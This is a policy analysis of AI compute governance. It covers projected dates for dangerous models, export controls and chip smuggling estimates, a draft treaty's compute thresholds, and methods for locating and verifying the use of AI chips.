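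For rules based on compute thresholds, the growth in the number of models covered matters more than the exact count. If regulators left a threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, they would have about seven times as many models to supervise in 2030 as at the start of 2027. Lower thresholds would cover many more models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP by May 2025, and only 156 of them were prominent enough for its main dataset. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²³ FLOP in six months.

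### Turning uncertain rates into a range of dates

A planner who is unsure how fast the compute needed for a dangerous model will fall should calculate a date for each plausible rate instead of averaging the rates first. Suppose the compute needed is equally likely to fall 1.2x or 6x a year. The owner of sixteen H100s would then have enough compute in either 47 years or less than five. The average rate of 3.6x gives 6.6 years, which hides the even chance that it takes less than five.

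Scharre's 95% ranges for doubling time are 5.3 to 13 months for algorithmic efficiency and 1.6 to 2.9 years for chip price-performance. At his central rates, the cost of training a given model falls a thousandfold in 5.2 years. Varying only the chip rate changes this to between 4.9 and 5.6 years, while varying only the algorithm rate changes it to between 3.6 and 7.1 years. Better measurements of algorithmic progress would therefore narrow the range of projections far more than better data on chips.

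The compute needed for a dangerous model is very uncertain. The table gives the year in which the small group with $10 million could finish one, counting from October 2026 and allowing a year for training. It assumes that nobody has built such a model yet. Each year, algorithms improve 1.6x and chips 1.2x in the slow case, 3x and 1.3x in the central case, and 6x and 1.5x in the fast case.

| Compute needed today | Slow | Central | Fast |
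|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2032 | 2030 | 2029 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2036 | 2031 | 2030 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 2039 | 2033 | 2031 |

To turn these dates into chances, the planner has to give each row and column a weight. Suppose the middle row and the middle column get 50% each, and the others 25% each. If the rows and columns are independent, the chance of each date is the product of its row and column weights. Adding the chances of all the dates up to the end of a given year gives the chance that the group could finish by then. That chance is 6% for 2029, 31% for 2030 and 62% for 2031. There is a 19% chance that the group would need until 2036 or later.

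The most likely year for a dangerous model is 2031, but a government that accepts only a 5% chance of failure would need its measures working by 2028. The chance of such a model already exceeds 5% in 2029, and its training would start a year earlier.

The weights are judgements, and the table leaves out some events that could bring the dates forward. A new method that cut the compute needed by a factor of 60, the 2024 estimate of the Transformer's gain, would move the central date from 2031 to 2028 if it appeared soon and worked on the group's budget. If a company built the dangerous model first and released the model's weights, the group could download them the same day.

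## Controlling the production and sale of AI chips

Governments can push these dates back by reducing the number of chips an actor can get. If the actor doesn't yet have enough compute, the delay depends on how far the control cuts its supply and how fast algorithms improve:

*delay in years = log(compute without the control ÷ compute with it) ÷ log(yearly fall in the compute needed)*

If a control leaves an actor with a tenth of the chips it would otherwise have had, it delays that actor by 1.3 years when the compute needed for a dangerous model falls sixfold each year, and by 2.1 years when it falls threefold. It doesn't delay an actor that still has enough chips for such a model.

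### From lithography to sale

Making an AI chip starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on discs of silicon called wafers. Factories turn the wafers into processors. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, and packaging plants join it to the processors. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip and usually sells it. Governments could intervene at any of these steps, but a determined state could replace some of them much more easily than others.

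| Step | Main firms | What a control would do | Time to replace the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML alone for the most advanced machines | Keep new factories from making the best chips | Over 10 years |
| Factories | A few, mainly TSMC | Cut off supply to chosen designers | 5 to 10 years for TSMC's quality |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Limit how many AI chips a state can finish | 3 to 5 years |
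| Packaging | TSMC and several assembly companies | Hold up finished processors | 1 to 3 years |
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Huawei and others | Little, since China has its own designers | Already replaced in China |
| Sale | A few chip companies, many server makers and cloud companies | Raise prices and reduce volume | Months, by finding another seller |

Most of the times in the table are rough judgements. The ten-year figure comes from a guess in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* that even a technologically advanced country would need over a decade to replicate the supply chain. The article was published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues for a halt.

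The most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, weigh about 200 tons and cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling them to China since 2019, so Chinese factories use older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Seven years after the Dutch ban, China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, still makes AI processors with DUV machines, which is consistent with the ten-year guess but doesn't confirm it.

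DUV machines can make AI chips, but the process is slow and wasteful. Industry insiders put the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) earlier put yields at less than 50% for SMIC and 90% for TSMC. By either estimate, SMIC has to process about twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips.

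Chipmakers also have to know who their customers are acting for. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made over 2 million processors for shell companies acting for Huawei after export controls took effect. Each processor has about 38% of an H100's speed. If they all worked and Huawei found enough memory for them, they would equal about 760,000 H100s, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

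Memory may now be the tighter limit. American rules bar the three main producers from selling high-bandwidth memory to China. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making it in volume by November 2026, though Huawei was shipping its own without saying where it came from. China already has large producers of ordinary memory, so three to five years seems long enough for it to replace the foreign supply.

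Huawei's best chip in mid-2025 was a third as fast as Nvidia's. Its software was a bigger handicap. Developers complained that Huawei's tools were unstable and poorly documented, and many companies kept their Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run finished models. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that the company has moved the launch of its next flagship chip from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. Huawei plans to roughly double computing power with each generation until 2029.

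### American rules at the end of 2026

The United States has changed its policy several times on which AI chips China may buy. It banned sales of the most advanced chips in 2022 and tightened the ban a year later. In April 2025 it also required a licence for Nvidia's weaker H20, but it relented in July. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more memory.

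Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, reviews each application separately. Shipments to China may not exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers for domestic use. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and they incur a 25% tariff as they pass through the country.

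A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes a larger gap, which generally let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not legally import. BIS (2026) wants to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a conversion of that amount to about 750 H100s.

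National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the BIS rule counts data centres that share work as one and requires exporters to keep records of who owns their customers. The rule also applies to chips already abroad if their use changes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, because BIS sees a risk that chips sent there will end up in China. Chip factories and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that an unapproved designer's chip is not meant for a data centre.

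The limit will need regular revision. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s perform about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, roughly a hundredth of the 10²⁷ FLOP assumed in the worked projection. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, 750 H100s will be enough by the middle of 2029.

Congress may go further. In early December, Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which had not yet passed:

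- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict most of the remaining DUV machines, and companies such as ASML would need permission to service those already in China.

### What China bought, made and smuggled

Beijing has limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips more than Washington has. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries came in August, and that most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import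 approval*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of this generation of chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, if Epoch AI is right that smuggled chips made up a third of the total. The chips in Hong Kong would have added another 30%.

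Chinese factories could not fill the gap. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and aimed for 400,000 chips of the 910 series in 2025. The 2025 target would equal 150,000 to 300,000 H100e, depending on the mix of models. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) forecast that Chinese output would be 1–4% of American production in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. The share could fall even while Chinese output grew, because American companies were expanding faster. DeepSeek nevertheless plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

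Smugglers probably supplied more computing power than Huawei in 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought in the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips that year, three times as much as in 2024. There are no records of successful smuggling, so Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends of the trade.

On the export side, Epoch AI collected indictments and news reports about chips that had gone missing or left legal channels. The allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases account for about 90% of that total, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then raised the estimate to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about 25% of smuggling is detected.

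At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. Reporters had found 70 to 100 dealers, and Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 for 2024, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It added about a fifth for buyers who import chips without a dealer. It then repeated both calculations many times with random values from these ranges.

| Starting point | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
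|---|---|---|
| Chips diverted from legal channels | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined estimate | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The detection rate is the weakest assumption. Epoch AI based it partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range of 10% to 80% could alone change the result eightfold. The combined range is narrower partly because Epoch AI averaged the two sets of results. Still, an earlier estimate by an analyst at ChinaTalk was 452,000 H100e, well within that range. None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

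Export controls have therefore made chips scarcer and more expensive in China but have not kept large quantities out. A server with eight H200s cost more than $900,000 there by the end of October 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier. It takes 80,000 H100e to train the model in the worked projection within a year, and smugglers had probably brought in eight times that number by the end of 2025. Those chips went to many buyers, some of whom ordered a few hundred at a time, so a state would have to gather them before it could train the model.

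If no chips are exported or smuggled to China, IFP expects the United States to get 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales to China would reduce that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Comparing the two low figures, and then the two high figures, implies that perfect controls would reduce China's new supply relative to America's by a factor of about 7 to 18, compared with unlimited H200 sales. At 6x a year, that equals 1.1 to 1.6 years.

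### Do controls build up a rival's industry?

Opponents of the MATCH Act argue that controls push a rival to develop its own replacements for the restricted goods. Chinese companies' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times. If Western toolmakers leave, their Chinese competitors gain customers and can hire their local staff. ASML got 19% of its revenue from China in the first nine months of 2026, and that revenue helps fund the research that keeps it ahead. Later controls would also have no effect on a state with its own supply chain.

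IFP replies that China is pursuing self-sufficiency whatever the United States sells. Chinese companies want far more AI chips than Chinese factories can make, so imports add to the total instead of replacing local production. Beijing can also guarantee demand for local chips by ordering companies to buy them. Beijing's behaviour since then supports IFP, because in 2026 it was turning away chips that Washington had agreed to sell. The forecast in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* therefore looks less like a result of American controls than it once would have.

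The reply is weaker for machines than for chips, because a Chinese company that can't buy a DUV machine has a strong reason to help a local supplier improve one. But each machine sold adds to Chinese chip output for years, and Chinese factories more than doubled their stock of these machines while the controls were in force. A government worried mainly about the next five years should probably restrict the machines, since a new toolmaker takes longer than that to catch up. The case for restricting them is less clear in a plan that has to last until 2050.

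The MATCH Act would also hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it needs DUV machines to make more.

### Licensing, tracking or dismantling

The mildest of three levels of control is to allow AI chip sales only to licensed buyers, which is roughly what the United States does for part of the world. This approach relies on sellers to check their customers, and sellers lose track of the chips once a licensed buyer passes them on.

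Tracking every new chip would deal with resale. Nvidia and other companies had said that such tracking was untested and might not be possible, but in early December Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its software for locating chips. A smuggler could disconnect a chip, but the authorities would then at least know that it was missing and who had bought it.

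Tracking chips would have done little to delay a country with China's other sources of computing power. If smuggled chips provide a third of that power, ending all smuggling would set the country back by less than three months at a growth rate of 6x a year. Tracking would delay a state with no other supplier for longer. If it stopped nine-tenths of the smuggling, that state would fall 1.3 years behind. Tracking does not affect chips sold before it began, and better algorithms make those chips more useful every year.

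Dismantling advanced chip production is the most drastic level. Its supporters want a long breakout time, meaning the time between a state's decision to break an agreement and its first dangerous model. A long breakout time lets other governments notice the violation, negotiate and, if necessary, use force before the model exists. For a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP, breakout time depends on what the agreement leaves in place:

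| What the state still has | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| 300,000 H100e or more | Days to about three months |
| Advanced factories but no AI chips | Roughly a year |
| Neither chips nor advanced factories | Possibly over ten years |

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that halting AI chip production would be fairly simple because inspectors would have to watch only a few suppliers. Factories could go on making processors for phones, but a state that seized such a factory could switch it back to making AI chips. Even brief production would be enough for a year-long training run, since Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, 25 times what such a run would need.

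To get a breakout time of ten years, governments would have to destroy the chip factories or their lithography machines. Destroying only the EUV machines would not be enough, because SMIC can make AI chips with DUV machines. The 200,000 chips that Huawei reportedly made in 2024 equal about 76,000 H100e, almost enough for the run, though some probably contained processors from TSMC. If an agreement left SMIC's DUV machines running, China would have a breakout time of a year or two, but removing them would cut the supply of ordinary chips for cars and electronics. Governments would also have to remove the AI chips already in use, or breakout would still take only weeks.

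Hidden chips would also matter more. A covert project with 100,000 H100e would have half a percent of the computing power sold by the end of 2025. If every other state gave up its chips, the project would have nearly all the computing power that remained. No one else would have better models to defend themselves with, and each state would have more to gain from cheating.

Supporters reply that in a world without large data centres and robot factories, a hidden project would have trouble turning a clever model into military power, and other states would see it building those facilities. This is persuasive about conquest but not about a pathogen or a cyberattack, which need no such industry. Supporters also expect the hidden chips to wear out. If heavily used chips last about five years, the project would have to succeed within that time.

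That depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the danger level is 10²⁹ FLOP and algorithms improve 6x a year, the project would have to wait about two and a half years, and its chips would last longer than that. But if dismantling left researchers with a hundredth of today's compute for experiments, and the rate of progress scaled with the square root of compute, algorithms would improve only about 1.2x a year and the wait would grow to 24 years. The square root is a guess, but the example shows why dismantling could do far more than stop the sale of new chips.

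### What each level costs and whom it stops

Public spending and forgone benefits rise steeply from tracking to dismantling, but the loss of privacy does not. The entries below are annual estimates unless noted otherwise.

| Cost | Licensed buyers only | Tracking every new chip | Dismantling production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public spending | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Perhaps twice as much | Hundreds of billions once, if owners get compensation |
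| Forgone benefits | About $10 billion in Nvidia sales, plus the buyers' losses | Little more | $1 trillion or more |
| Privacy and freedom | Data centres must check who owns their customers | Companies disclose where their chips are | Few inspections of individuals, but a ban on an industry |
| Risk of conflict | Trade retaliation and disputes with allies | Similar, plus fears of spying | Low if all major states agree, very high if some impose it |

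The $10 billion figure is Nvidia's quarterly sales of $2.4 billion extended over a full year. The $1 trillion figure is what companies now spend on AI each year. They presumably expect to get at least that much back, and their customers should benefit too. The Dutch trade minister has already objected to American pressure on ASML. Persuading the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, China and the United States to close their most valuable factories would be much harder.

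The next table gives the delay for each actor, assuming it doesn't already have enough compute and the central rates apply.

| Actor | Licensed buyers only | Tracking every new chip | Dismantling production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert project in a signatory state | None, since it can buy through licensed companies | None for chips already hidden, but it can't easily add more | None if algorithms keep improving 6x a year; about 20 years at 10²⁹ FLOP if research slows as above |
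| State outside any agreement | 1.1 to 1.6 years if enforcement is perfect | Three months more, or 1.3 years if it relies on smuggling | Over ten years, but only if it also loses its chips and factories |
| Company | As long as sellers and courts enforce the law | The same, with earlier warning | The same, and it can't expand |
| Small group | About a year | Little more, since it can use gaming cards | At least another year |

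Black-market prices cause the small group's first year of delay. At over $110,000 for each H200, $10 million buys about 90 chips instead of 330. Dismantling adds another year because chips stop getting cheaper, and it adds more if scarcity raises their price.

Licensing and tracking cost so little that they would be worthwhile even if they delayed dangerous AI development only briefly, and tracking is more valuable the sooner it starts. If Broadcom kept shipping chips at its recent rate and 1.5% of them went missing, the missing chips would add up to 90,000 H100e in nine months, enough to train the model in the worked projection within a year.

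## Finding existing chips and monitoring their use

Controls on new chips don't affect the 20 million H100e that buyers already had by the end of 2025. To keep anyone from training a dangerous model on those chips, governments would have to find them, put them where inspectors can see them and check what they run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty to do this, led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues work at MIRI and want the halt on such training to last as long as necessary, possibly for decades.

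### From sales records to registered sites

The search for existing chips would start with sales records from Nvidia, TSMC and server makers, and a law could require every owner to report its chips. Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart judge that countries could begin such inspections immediately, because they require access to buildings but no new technology.

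Finding undeclared chips is harder. Governments can search for them using satellites, infrared cameras, electricity records, informants and intelligence agencies. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes methods that need little or no access to the suspected country, such as satellites, from methods that need its approval, such as inspections.

Export controls don't provide that approval. The American rules of January 2026 make sellers check who their customers are and how well those customers guard the chips. But as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out, buyers in China can redirect chips after import or use shell companies to hide who they are, and American officials have little leverage there.

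Public documents can still reveal a lot. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* relays a Bloomberg report on projects that local authorities in western China had approved. One state-owned site was to have about 80,500 Hopper chips, enough to train the model in the worked projection in a year. The other 38 would have averaged about 900 each and been much harder to spot from space. The plans don't prove that the chips arrived. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore recommends satellite images as one check among several.

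Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. A hidden data centre may be hard to detect, and several data centres can work together as one. A few factories make the chips, so inspectors can track them from the time they are made.

Once governments know where the chips are, they can move them to registered sites, which leaves far fewer places to watch. Any large collection of chips elsewhere is then a violation, so inspectors don't have to prove what it was for.

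### How many chips would stay hidden

The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate about 98.5% of existing chips. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that this is possible because most chips are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant generates, and investigators can trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

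The remaining 1.5% was about 300,000 H100e at the end of 2025. It would be 1.5 million at the end of 2027 if the world's stock grows as Dean forecast, so an equally thorough search that starts two years later would leave five times as much compute hidden.

A single covert project would have only some of those chips. China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, so its share of the hidden chips would be about 30,000 if the search worked equally well everywhere. Today that is too few to train the model in the worked projection within a year, but it would be enough about six and a half months from now if the compute needed falls 6x a year.

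The search may not work equally well everywhere. Smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total by Epoch AI's median estimate, and their buyers have tried to stay out of the records. To leave only 30,000 H100e hidden in China, investigators would have to find more than 95% of the 660,000 H100e that were smuggled, even if they found every other chip. Indictments and news reports have so far accounted for fewer than half of the smuggled chips.

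Elsewhere, the estimate is more plausible. Epoch AI has traced 78% of the world's frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, mostly without the power to demand records. Governments with that power should do much better, though knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project calls its analysis of covert projects a best guess and says team members had different intuitions. A planner should probably allow for several times as many hidden chips in a country with a large black market.

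### Compute thresholds in law and in the draft treaty

Locating chips is useful only if there is a rule about how they may be used. The usual rule is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer has extra duties or may not train at all.

| Rule | Training compute | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
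| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |
| Draft treaty, monitored | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the run |
| Draft treaty, prohibited | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may train the model |

Existing laws rely on developers to report their own compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the European Union, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the reported figures. A 2023 American executive order also made cloud companies report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

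The draft treaty's training prohibition would apply to models much smaller than today's best. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could still run both models, but the treaty would prohibit them from training comparable ones with that much compute.

Scher and colleagues chose such a low threshold because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because better algorithms and data will make models trained at the threshold more capable. If a dangerous model needs 10²⁷ FLOP today and the requirement falls 6x a year, it will reach the 10²⁴ threshold in just under four years. At 3x a year, it will take more than six. The treaty would need a lower threshold within a few years unless it also slowed research.

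To enforce these limits, the treaty would allow no more than 16 H100e outside monitored sites. At 40% utilisation, sixteen H100s would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit supports the prohibition well. But they would pass 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so an owner of 16 unmonitored chips could train a model that needed approval without asking for it, and inspectors would have no routine way to notice.

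### How the number of sites grows

Lowering the limit on cluster size multiplies the number of sites that could hold a prohibited cluster. The data centres of the five largest American owners are well known, so the table leaves them out. For each cluster size, it gives the largest possible number of sites, calculated by dividing the almost 6 million H100e that everyone else had at the end of 2025 by that size.

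| Cluster size | Training compute in a year | Power | Most sites possible outside the five largest owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 130 MW | 60 |
| 10,000 H100e | 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 13 MW | 600 |
| 1,000 H100e | 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.3 MW | 6,000 |
| 100 H100e | 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 130 kW | 60,000 |
| 16 H100e | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 21 kW | 375,000 |

The real numbers would be lower, because many of these chips are in large clusters, but counts of data centres show a similar pattern. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) lists more than 350 projects above 100 megawatts announced since 2021, many of them not yet built. New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the number of data centres of all sizes at over 10,000. Inspectors could visit all the projects above 100 megawatts several times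 a year, but with a limit of 16 H100e they would also have to consider offices, university laboratories and private houses.

A cluster of 16 H100s draws about as much electricity as 17 American households, too little to stand out on a city street, so power use would no longer help inspectors find it. Enforcement at that scale would depend on sales records and on people reporting what they have seen.

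### Training spread over many small sites

A limit on cluster size is weaker if developers can train one model across many sites that are each below the limit. The draft treaty prohibits this by counting chips as one cluster if they work together over a network, or if the connection between them is faster than 25 gigabits per second. Few home or office internet connections are that fast.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulated such operations and proposed a further limit of 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory per cluster, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI calculates that this would nearly double the cost of training a frontier-scale model in secret and require five times as many sites. It would also make the rule stricter for law-abiding owners of newer chips, which have more memory. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so anyone with more than nine in one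 cluster would have to register.

A secret network would be detectable mainly because of the number of places and people involved. MIRI expects one to need tens of thousands of small installations, with technicians to set up and maintain each one. Any technician might talk, and inspectors could visit suspicious sites at short notice and look for links to others. If each of 10,000 sites had a 0.1% chance of discovery in a year, the chance that all of them stayed hidden would be about 0.005%. However, finding one site might not expose the rest, and no site can operate without chips, so thorough tracing of existing chips gives the best protection.

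MIRI's figures extrapolate from published experiments to much larger models than anyone has trained in a decentralised way. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest decentralised training run so far at about 0.1% of frontier scale. That gap is reassuring today, but if algorithms became 6x more efficient each year, a run of that size would match today's frontier models in about four years.

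### Checking what registered chips run

Chips at registered sites can still train a prohibited model, so someone has to check how their owners use them. One approach is compute accounting, in which the owner logs every job, inspectors verify the entries, and the two sides calculate whether the chips had enough unexplained time for a violation.

The lower the threshold, the more accurate the accounts of chip use have to be. To show that a site with 100,000 H100s hasn't secretly trained a model with 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, its owner has to account for all but 0.08% of the work the chips could have done. If the threshold were 10²⁷ FLOP, the owner would have to account for only a little over a fifth of that work.

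Inspectors can confirm entries by rerunning a random sample of the jobs on a small cluster that both sides trust. They can also compare the site's power use and network traffic with what the declared work should produce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from such measurements. Nobody has systematically tested it against an owner trying to deceive it. Its 5% error rate is also far too high for accounts that must be accurate to 0.08%.

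Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler physical restriction for chips that should only run finished models. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections within the group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers, but the updates that chips exchange during training are far larger. At 10 megabytes per second, sending one full update for a model with a trillion weights would take about 28 hours at one byte per weight. The restriction needs only minor changes to existing equipment. It suits models that produce text better than those that produce video, which needs much more traffic, and it would become weaker if developers learned to train with less communication.

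*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines methods like these into six "layers". Once complete, each layer should be able to reveal a violation on its own.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they run | Rivals may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing | Basic features exist, but secure metering needs years of research |
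| Network taps | Devices record data that chips exchange | Traffic inside a cluster is hard to capture | Feasible for outside links, but still a proposal |
| Sensors | Meters compare power use with declared work | Needs trusted clusters and better tests | Meters exist, but the analysis is unfinished |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Staff may be few or loyal | Could start now |
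| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | People may lie successfully | Could start now |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on suspected projects | Others can't easily check the findings | Already in use |

Several layers together could meet a strict limit on the chance of missing a violation. If each layer independently has a 50% chance of missing one, the three that rely on people would all miss it 12.5% of the time, and all six would miss it 1.6% of the time. A government that accepts a 5% risk would also need some of the technical layers. But a state that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens whistleblowing and interviews at the same time, so the three layers that rely on people would do worse than this calculation suggests.

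Baker and colleagues designed the layers for projects that use thousands of chips for months. The layers would not help much with someone who trains a model on 16 chips.

### What is ready and what the law requires

The technical measure closest to practical use may be a tap on the links between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a design in which devices on every wire in or out compute a hash of the data passing through, a short code that changes if the data changes. An auditor can later demand the original data, check it against the code and examine it in a secure facility. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that such taps would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. For a cluster with $7 billion of hardware, that would be less than $700,000.

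Location checks built into chips could also help. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres. Each chip proves its identity with a secret key, but Scher and Thiergart consider existing chips too poorly protected against a state that wants to extract it. The location software that Nvidia announced in December could therefore expose ordinary resale more easily than it could stop a government. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be tracked, but Congress had not passed it by early December.

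Secure metering, in which a chip counts its own operations and can stop at a limit, is much further away. H100s already contain counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and owners can tamper with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a better system would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began now, most chips would have secure meters by 2032–2034. Sixteen H100s might be enough to train a dangerous model by 2031, so a government that waited for secure meters could easily be too late.

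Alexander is more optimistic about the systems that the AI Futures Project wants to install in registered data centres, and expects them to take one or two years. He has also recommended grants to organisations building them. In the meantime, inspectors allowed to stay at the sites can do some of this work. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to prepare verification measures through its AI dialogue with China. This would at least reveal what access each side might accept.

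### The delay and its price

Monitoring only large clusters has a very different effect from monitoring everything above 16 H100e. The table uses a danger level of 10²⁷ FLOP and the central rates, under which the compute needed falls 3x a year for the small group and 6x a year for everyone else.

| Actor | Monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100e | Monitoring everything above 16 H100e |
|---|---|---|
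| Covert project in a signatory state | Little, because it could gather chips from smaller sites | About half a year with 30,000 hidden H100e, none with 300,000 |
| State outside any agreement | None | None |
| Company | As long as governments enforce the law | The same, with fewer places to hide |
| Small group | None | About 2.8 years at 3x a year, because it can keep 16 H100e instead of 330 |

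Public spending would be modest in either case. Ten permanent inspectors at each of the roughly 2,000 possible clusters of 10,000 H100e, at $200,000 a year each, would cost $4 billion a year, or 0.4% of what companies spend on AI. Annual visits to 375,000 smaller sites at $5,000 each would add almost $2 billion. These unit costs are guesses, but even if the true costs were five times higher, the total would be small compared with the forgone benefits.

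Monitoring chips would take away few benefits. Alexander guesses that the AI Futures Project's rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. An increase of 3% would cost the industry about $30 billion a year and offset about six weeks of the normal decline in chip prices. Prohibiting new models above 10²⁴ FLOP would take away far more, because nobody would get the medicines, software or scientific results that better models might have produced. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty has this drawback and that the United States would give up its lead.

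The loss of privacy depends on how small the monitored sites are. Alexander compares rules for chip factories and data centres with American rules for addictive medicines, which burden manufacturers and pharmacies without turning the country into a police state. He helped write the plan he is defending, but the comparison is fair for large data centres, since few people own one. It fits a 16-chip limit less well, because many universities and small companies would have to move their hardware to someone else's building and let strangers examine their work. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could leak secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power, so they recommend limiting it to large-scale computing.

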